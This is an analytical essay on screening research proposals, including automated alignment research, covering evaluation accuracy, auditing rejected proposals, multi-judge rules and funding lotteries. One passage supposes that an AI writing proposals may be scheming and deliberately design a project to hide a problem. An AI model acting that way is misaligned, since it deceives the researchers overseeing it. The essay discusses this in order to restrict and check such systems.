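Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), is more hopeful, mainly because some of this work is much easier to evaluate than the rest. The easiest work can be judged by a measurement, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much other alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Researchers have to decide whether an experiment was sensible and what its results mean, but they can test a disputed interpretation with another experiment.

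Proposals for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, are the hardest to judge. This research includes identifying new ways AI could become dangerous, choosing an overall strategy, and deciding what a convincing case for safety must contain. The long disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest that people have a weak record on such questions. TASTE covers only proposals for experiments, so agreement on conceptual proposals could be even lower than 53%.

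Carlsmith suggests automating experimental alignment research first and using it to find better ways to evaluate the rest. Researchers could, for instance, test which kinds of AI assistance help people spot bad arguments. They could also examine both a piece of work and the process that produced it. A colleague's past behaviour gives some reason to believe they are trying to get the right answer, and careful testing might eventually provide similar evidence about an AI.

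Screeners could keep records of how well each proposal generator does on problems that can be scored reliably. A good record would be some reason to read its conceptual proposals more carefully. But Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can check whether a skill carries over to a task whose results they can't evaluate, so it's unclear how strong a reason this is.

The two accounts agree that conceptual judgement is difficult, but they differ on how much trouble it causes within experimental work. Carlsmith expects repeated experiments to resolve many disputes. Bowkis and colleagues stress that even a routine-looking automated test involves choices about which behaviour to look for and what counts as a failure. A laboratory can therefore repeat such a test many times and still measure the wrong thing.

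Some researchers hope to avoid much of the difficulty by turning alignment problems into ones that can be scored. Wen and colleagues, who ran the weak-to-strong experiment, argued that the main bottleneck was shifting from having ideas to designing good measurements. They also questioned whether research taste matters if agents can try many different approaches and keep what works. The August study of AI agents by Chen and colleagues supports this for ten known kinds of bad behaviour. It used a benchmark to compare methods, and the agents' best methods beat the researchers' best ideas.

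This approach can greatly reduce the number of proposals a reader has to judge, but someone still has to use judgment to choose the benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. A proposal to measure such a failure may be more useful than another hundred methods for reducing a familiar one, but no benchmark exists to score it.

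### What the screen may lose

A screen that relies on quick tests can reject conceptual work without anyone judging it to be bad. Suppose a laboratory has 500 testable proposals and 500 conceptual ones of equal quality, and keeps the 50 with the highest expected value. If the accuracy is 0.6 for tests and 0.3 for readers of conceptual proposals, only about two of the 50 will be conceptual. As with novel proposals, ranking the two kinds separately avoids this, although somebody must then decide how many places each kind gets.

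A funder who insisted on a measurable result at the start might have rejected AI debate years before anyone could test it. In debate, AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge a question too hard to answer alone. Carlsmith lists the original 2018 paper as an example of conceptual alignment research, and says that ideas about overseeing stronger AI systems have since become easier to test as models improved.

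Other projects turn a vague worry into a question that an experiment could answer. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) gives the example of defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to be confident that a test detects it. In this personal note about one team's plans, Africa reported that three of the team's five research agendas still lacked the right precise questions. Africa expected AI to help suggest definitions but doubted it could choose the right one within 18 months. If Africa is right, a laboratory that drops this work because it lacks a metric could end up short of the metrics its automated researchers need.

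A screen can also lose directions that current researchers don't like. The proposals behind TASTE came from a few areas of experimental safety research and had to suit a four-month fellowship, and the ten judges came from two research communities. A model trained on their preferences might become very good at recognising a solid fellowship project but mark down a three-year theoretical programme or a method from a field none of the judges knows. If several laboratories used the same model, a proposal rejected by one would probably be rejected by the others.

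In the weak-to-strong experiment, the researchers expected many directions to fail and learned from a score that they were wrong. If reviewers mistakenly rejected conceptual work, they would probably have no such evidence of their error.

### When a false acceptance costs more

Losing a good idea is usually worse than spending a little time on a bad one. In alignment the balance can reverse, depending on what people will do with the result. A simple formula helps to show when. If p is the chance that a proposal is sound, the expected gain from accepting it is:

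p·V − (1 − p)·q·H − c

V is the value of a sound proposal, and c is the cost of carrying it out. H is the harm if people rely on a false result, and q is the chance that they do so when the proposal is unsound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 10%, V is 100, H is 1,000 and c is 1. Rejecting a sound proposal then loses about 100 in value.

| Use of the result | q | Cost of a false acceptance | Expected gain from accepting |
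|---|---|---|---|
| To suggest further experiments | 0.1% | 2 | 8 |
| To declare a system safe, without another check | 20% | 201 | −171 |
| To declare a system safe, after an independent check | 0.5% | 6 | 4.5 |

The proposal is the same in every row, and it becomes too dangerous to accept only when people would rely on its result without checking it. Rejecting it would prevent the harm, but an independent check would also prevent it while keeping the chance of a valuable discovery. The check has to use different assumptions, because a second team with the same assumptions could approve the same false result.

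A bad safety metric is especially harmful because other researchers may spend months optimising their systems for it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a metric can spread to all the work that uses it. A laboratory might therefore fund new metrics generously but be slow to let automated researchers optimise for them.

The danger is also greater if the AI writing the proposals may be scheming, because it could deliberately design a project to hide a problem. Carlsmith regards using such a system as a last resort, and would at first restrict it to work that people can check very thoroughly. Under that restriction, even a promising conceptual proposal should wait unless researchers can develop and defend the idea without relying on the system's arguments.

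## Checking the rejects and reserving places by lot

To learn which good ideas it has lost, a funder has to check the rejected proposals or screen some proposals whose value it already knows. If the losses look serious, it can add another judge, let a reader advance a favourite that would otherwise be rejected, or fill some places by drawing lots.

### Sampling the rejects

Lawyers face the same problem on a larger scale. In an American lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails for those relevant to the case, and software often discards most of them before anyone reads them. To check the software, lawyers can run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded emails and count the relevant ones. According to ACEDS's *There is no one-size-fits-all sample size appropriate for TAR validation*, many prefer this test to other checks because its result is easier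 to interpret.

It is also easy to read too much into the result. Suppose a funder rejects 900 proposals, and experts re-read 100 of them at random and find nothing good. If 3% of the rejects were good, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. So as many as 27 of the rejects, or about 3%, may be good. In the example near the start of this topic, a screen kept 12 good proposals and left eight among 900 rejects. An audit of 100 rejects would find none of those eight about 39% of the time, and the funder would know only that recall was between 31% and 100%.

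A low share of good proposals among the rejects doesn't prove that recall is high. In that example, recall was only 60%, yet more than 99% of the rejects deserved rejection because few proposals were good. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) makes the same point about systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question.

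The accepted pile needs checking too. A funder that knew it had rejected eight good proposals but assumed all 100 accepted proposals were good would calculate recall as 100/108, or 93%. ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* warns that lawyers who sample only the discards can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the other piles.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required a check of rejected documents in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Where software had done part of the screening, the sample had to include 500 accepted documents, 500 that people had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded without anyone reading them. An expert then had to judge all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The table applies the court's method to invented figures.

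| Pile | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 10,000 | 450 of 500 | 9,000 |
| Rejected by people | 20,000 | 10 of 500 | 400 |
| Excluded by software | 170,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 1,700 |

Estimated recall is 9,000 out of 11,100, or 81%. The order treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not as proof of one, because adequacy also depends on whether the missed documents contain anything new. Likewise, losing eight proposals that are variations on an idea the funder kept does far less harm than losing eight with different ideas.

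Samples of this size work because relevant documents are fairly common. A random sample has to contain about 385 relevant documents to estimate recall to within five percentage points, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). If 2% of proposals are good, finding 385 good ones means reading more than 19,000.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's less demanding method tests whether recall has reached a chosen target by calculating how likely the sample would be if recall were lower. For the funder with 12 good proposals, recall is below 80% if at least four more remain among the 900 rejects. To rule that out with 95% confidence, the funder would have to re-read 474 rejects, more than half the reading the screen was supposed to save, and find nothing good. On real systematic reviews, the method saved 17% of the work on average.

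Many reviewers skip such checks. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded studies that nobody read. In 57 of them, the reviewers did not explain how they decided where to stop reading.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

A lawyer can usually tell whether an email is relevant by re-reading it, but an expert who re-reads a research proposal is still guessing how good it is, and may guess no better than the first reader did.

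When good proposals are rare, most of the rejects that even a careful auditor praises can be mistakes. Suppose an auditor recognises 60% of good proposals and wrongly praises 5% of the others. Among 900 rejects with eight good ones, the auditor would praise about 49, and only about five of those would be good. A funder that took all 49 to be good would conclude that its screen had lost about six times as many good ideas as it really had.

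An audit by reading is therefore more useful for finding patterns in what the filter rejects than for measuring recall. If the auditor notices that the filter removed every proposal on one topic, or mistook a new method for a duplicate, the funder can correct that without knowing how many good ideas were lost. To measure the loss, someone has to carry out the rejected proposals. This is realistic when agents can test a method for a few dollars, as in the alignment experiments on known kinds of bad behaviour. A laboratory could test 300 rejects, and if none worked, it could be fairly confident that no more than 1% of all the rejects would pass the same test.

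### Planting proposals of known value

A funder can also take 20 projects that turned out well, rewrite each as the proposal that might have preceded it, and mix these into the pile. If 16 pass the screen, its estimated recall, the share of good proposals it keeps, is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 250 planted proposals. That is practical if a language model reads them, but not if people do and each has time for only 60.

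The result applies only to ideas like the planted ones. If all ten conventional planted ideas survived but only six of the ten unusual ones did, overall recall would be 80%, but recall for unusual ideas would be 60%. Successful projects are also an easy test, because most of them had already passed someone's screen. Projects that several funders rejected before they succeeded would be a harder test, though there are few of them.

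Language models may recognise a published project, so the planted proposals should come from unpublished work or work newer than the model's training data. The funder should also plant some known failures, since a screen that accepts everything would also accept every known success. It should compare the planted proposals' scores with the cutoff but not give them places, so that they don't displace real proposals.

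### Returning to the near misses

If the funder can reread only a few rejected proposals, most of them should be from just below the cutoff. This helps more when the screen is more accurate. Suppose a screen keeps the top 100 of 1,000 proposals and rejects one whose true quality is at the top-1% line. With r = 0.7, there is a 57% chance that the screen ranked the lost proposal between 101st and 200th. With r = 0.3, the chance is only 23%, which is still twice the chance of finding it in a random sample of 100 rejects.

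A funder can't estimate recall across all the rejects by rereading only proposals near the cutoff, because they aren't a random sample. If it has capacity for 100 second readings, it might use 70 on near misses and 30 on a random sample of the other rejects.

Some mistaken rejections become apparent only years later. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) followed up 10,625 papers rejected by the machine-learning conference ICLR and found citation records for about 70% of them. Rejected proposals are harder to trace, but a laboratory that keeps them can rescore them when it gets a better judge and re-read those whose scores rise the most.

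### One judge or several

How a funder combines its judges' verdicts also affects which mistakes it makes. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every judge approves it. In a polyarchy, any judge can approve it, so a project that one rejects gets another chance. If each of two independent judges approves a project with probability p, the chances that it goes ahead are:

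hierarchy: p²

polyarchy: p(2 − p)

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are good, and that each judge approves 70% of the good ones and 20% of the others. To count the readings, suppose also that nobody reads a proposal once it has been accepted or rejected.

| Rule | Good proposals kept (of 20) | Others kept (of 980) | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 14 | 196 | 1,000 |
| Both judges must approve | 10 | 39 | 1,210 |
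| Either judge may approve | 18 | 353 | 1,790 |
| Two pairs: either pair may approve, if both its members agree | 15 | 77 | 2,356 |

Requiring both judges to approve removes most of the false acceptances but rejects half of the good proposals. Letting either judge approve keeps nearly all the good ones but accepts a third of all proposals. Two pairs of judges make fewer errors of both kinds than one judge, but must do more than twice as much reading. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz showed that repeating this structure can bring the errors arbitrarily close to zero, so only the cost of judging prevents a perfect screen in their model.

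The two simpler rules differ only when the judges disagree. On average, they disagree here on 8.4 good proposals and 314 others, so accepting split decisions is worthwhile if a good proposal gains at least 37 times as much as a poor one wastes. Under the earlier invented figures, in which a good proposal is worth 200 hours, either judge's approval should be enough if the next step is a one-hour reading, but both should have to approve if it is a 20-hour experiment.

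The "la Caixa" Foundation's first gate follows the generous rule, while CRANE's had only one judge. Under either rule, a second judge makes less difference the more errors the two judges share.

Yes-or-no votes also discard information. Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024), in *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, simulated judges who were less accurate the further a project lay from their own expertise. When the budget covered only a few of many projects, majority voting did poorly. Adding up each project's position in the judges' rankings often did better than even averaging their scores, because a ranking limits how far one judge's large error can move a project. Giving a project to a single judge was better only when the organisation knew the right expert.

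### A screen with two stages

Suppose a language model with r = 0.3 screens 1,000 distinct proposals and removes the half it scores lowest. Four readers, each also with r = 0.3, then score the other 500, and their average score has an accuracy of about 0.53. They pass any proposal whose average score is above the cutoff that would select the top 20% of all 1,000. About 120 proposals pass.

By the survival formula, a proposal at the top-1% line has a 77% chance of getting past the model and a 68% chance of getting past the readers. If their errors are independent, its chance of getting past both is 0.77 × 0.68, or 52%. If the four readers instead read all 1,000 proposals and kept the best 120, its chance would be almost the same, 53%, but they would have to do twice as much reading.

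Errors shared by the model and the readers do little damage here. If their errors correlate at 0.5, about 160 proposals get through, and raising the cutoff to bring that back to 120 cuts the excellent proposal's chance of getting through to about 50%. Lower accuracy on unusual work does much more damage. If r is 0.1 for the model and 0.2 for the readers on some kind of proposal, an excellent one of that kind gets through only 21% of the time.

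If the laboratory finds room for 20 more proposals, it could draw them by lot from the roughly 880 rejects, giving each about a 2% chance. It could also draw them by lot from only the 100 rejects that came closest to the readers' cutoff, or take the closest 20.

| Use of 20 extra places | Added chance for a typical top-1% proposal | Added chance for an unusual one |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from all rejects | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
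| Draw from the 100 nearest misses | 2.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Take the 20 nearest misses | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |

Drawing lots among all the rejects is a poor way to recover lost ideas. Of the ten proposals in the top 1%, about four would be among the rejects, and a draw of 20 would include any of them only about 9% of the time. Reserving the places for near misses is better. For unusual proposals, drawing lots works about as well as following the scores, because their scores contain so little information.

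### Rescue votes

Some funders let a single reviewer overrule the rest. Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a vote that guarantees funding for one proposal. The US National Science Foundation calls this a golden ticket and has proposed trials of it in its 2027 budget request. The theory, as with letting any reader nominate a proposal, is that averaging reviewers' scores can screen out good proposals.

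Wang tested the theory on the rejected conference papers. For each year, Wang imagined accepting extra papers, equal to 10% of the number the conference had accepted, and tried several ways of choosing them. Wang then compared the methods by how highly the chosen papers ranked for citations two years later. Choosing the papers with the best average scores beat a random draw by 6.6 percentile points. Choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for the average score, did 1.1 points worse than a random draw, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

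Choosing papers by their highest single score did almost as well as choosing them by their average, beating the draw by 5.6 points. But papers with one very high score also tend to have good averages, and the advantage disappeared once Wang allowed for that. In 698 pairs of papers with the same average, papers that at least one reviewer thought good enough to accept did no better than papers that no reviewer did.

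This is fairly strong evidence that a lone high score adds little to an average, but weaker evidence against rescue votes. A reviewer with only one vote might save it for a proposal they know something about, and conference scores can't capture that choice. Mean citation rank is also a poor measure of the rare breakthroughs that rescue votes are meant to find, and the missing 30% of papers could include some. A cautious funder could give most extra places to the near misses and a few to rescue votes, ask each reviewer who casts a rescue vote to write down what the others overlooked, and compare the two groups later.

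### Lotteries at research funders

A partial lottery fills some places by random draw among proposals above a minimum standard. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses the mildest form. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) explains that proposals just above and below a funding line often have nearly identical scores, and that a small number of reviewers provides only weak evidence of any difference between them. The SNSF's statisticians therefore estimate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal rather than a single rank. If that range includes the funding line, the proposal may go into a draw.

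Research Professional News reported that the foundation tried this in a postdoctoral fellowship scheme from 2018 to 2020 before extending it to all its schemes. Reviewers still decide most outcomes.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, leaves much more to chance. Since 2022 its Fellows have checked only whether applications for grants of up to £10,000 meet a quality threshold. About 60% do, and a draw decides which of those are funded. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made 19% of applications, up from 13%, and won 17% of awards, up from 11%. Since both shares rose, the increase in awards probably came mostly from the change in who applied. The academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah,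 gave the same explanation in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), and added that losing applicants found it easier to tell their universities they had passed the quality test but been unlucky.

The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it is too early to know what the funded research achieved. None of these figures shows whether the lottery picks better or worse projects.

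Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) funds its top-rated proposals outright and draws lots among the next group. NERC (2025) found that success rates became slightly more equal between demographic groups, but most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. White applicants' success rate was about nine percentage points higher than other applicants', and even that gap was partly luck, since a more typical draw would have left it at about 12. NERC points out that a draw can't undo any bias in how reviewers sorted the proposals beforehand, though it takes few resources and spares panels from ranking proposals they can barely tell apart.

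A German foundation for innovation in higher education draws lots before any review to decide who may submit a full application. According to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), the share of women among its award winners rose from 38% to about 47%, and the estimated cost of review fell by about 68%. But a draw that eliminates half the applicants also eliminates, on average, half of the best ideas. Even a model whose scores correlate with quality at only r = 0.3 would do better: if it rejected the lower-scoring half, an idea at the top-1% threshold would have a 23% chance of being rejected.

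### What a lottery costs

The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) argues that luck has always helped decide which proposals above a certain quality get funded, and that drawing lots makes this explicit and saves time. In support, Wang cites Australian research on 620 grants that a panel funded, which found that 59% would sometimes have been rejected with different reviewers.

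Critics of lotteries quoted by 虎嗅网 argue that experts can see how a project builds on existing methods and questions, which a draw ignores, and that taxpayers may object to funding by luck. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that when every proposal above a threshold has the same chance, one can win while a clearly better one loses.

How much this matters depends on how wide the draw is. Suppose a funder has 200 places for 1,000 proposals and its panel has r = 0.5, but for unusual proposals r is only 0.2 and readers lower their scores by one standard deviation. The table gives the chance of funding for a proposal at the top-1% line.

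| How the funder fills 200 places | Typical proposal | Unusual proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 200 scores | 64% | 8% |
| Highest 150, then 50 drawn from the next 100 | 64% | 8% |
| All 200 drawn from the best 600 | 32% | 13% |
| Highest 180, then 20 drawn from 100 unusual proposals ranked 181st to 600th | 61% | 13% |

A narrow draw like the Swiss one barely lowers the best proposals' chances of funding, but it doesn't help unusual proposals, because most of them score too low to enter it. A draw as wide as the British Academy's helps them, but it halves an excellent typical proposal's chance of funding. Reserving a small draw for unusual proposals helps them just as much and lowers the chances of excellent typical proposals far less, provided the funder can tell which proposals are unusual.

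A draw also favors authors who submit many AI-generated proposals, because each proposal above the threshold is a separate entry. Suppose 100 authors each have one such proposal and there are ten places. If one author uses a language model to add 50 more that pass, that author holds 51 of the 150 entries and can expect to win about three places. A funder therefore needs to remove duplicates and limit entries per author before the draw. SNSF already allows each researcher only one application for project funding in 12 months, but it exempts those who lost in a draw (*Greater demand, fewer financial resources*), so they don't have to wait a year to reapply.

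### Learning from the draw

A lottery also creates a fair comparison, because its winners and losers differ only by chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among shortlisted applications since 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues compared winners with losers, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. HERC, the Oxford research centre that took part, describes the results as inconclusive on whether funding affected later output.

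A laboratory that wants to know whether its screen is discarding good proposals could set aside a few places for rejects drawn entirely at random, and compare their results with those of the proposals it chose. If 1% of the rejects are good, twenty such places will include a good one only about 18% of the time. But over ten rounds the laboratory would have carried out 200 random rejects, and if the chosen proposals did no better, it would have good reason to replace the screen. On problems where results are hard to verify, the laboratory would have to rely on planted proposals whose flaws or merits it already knew.
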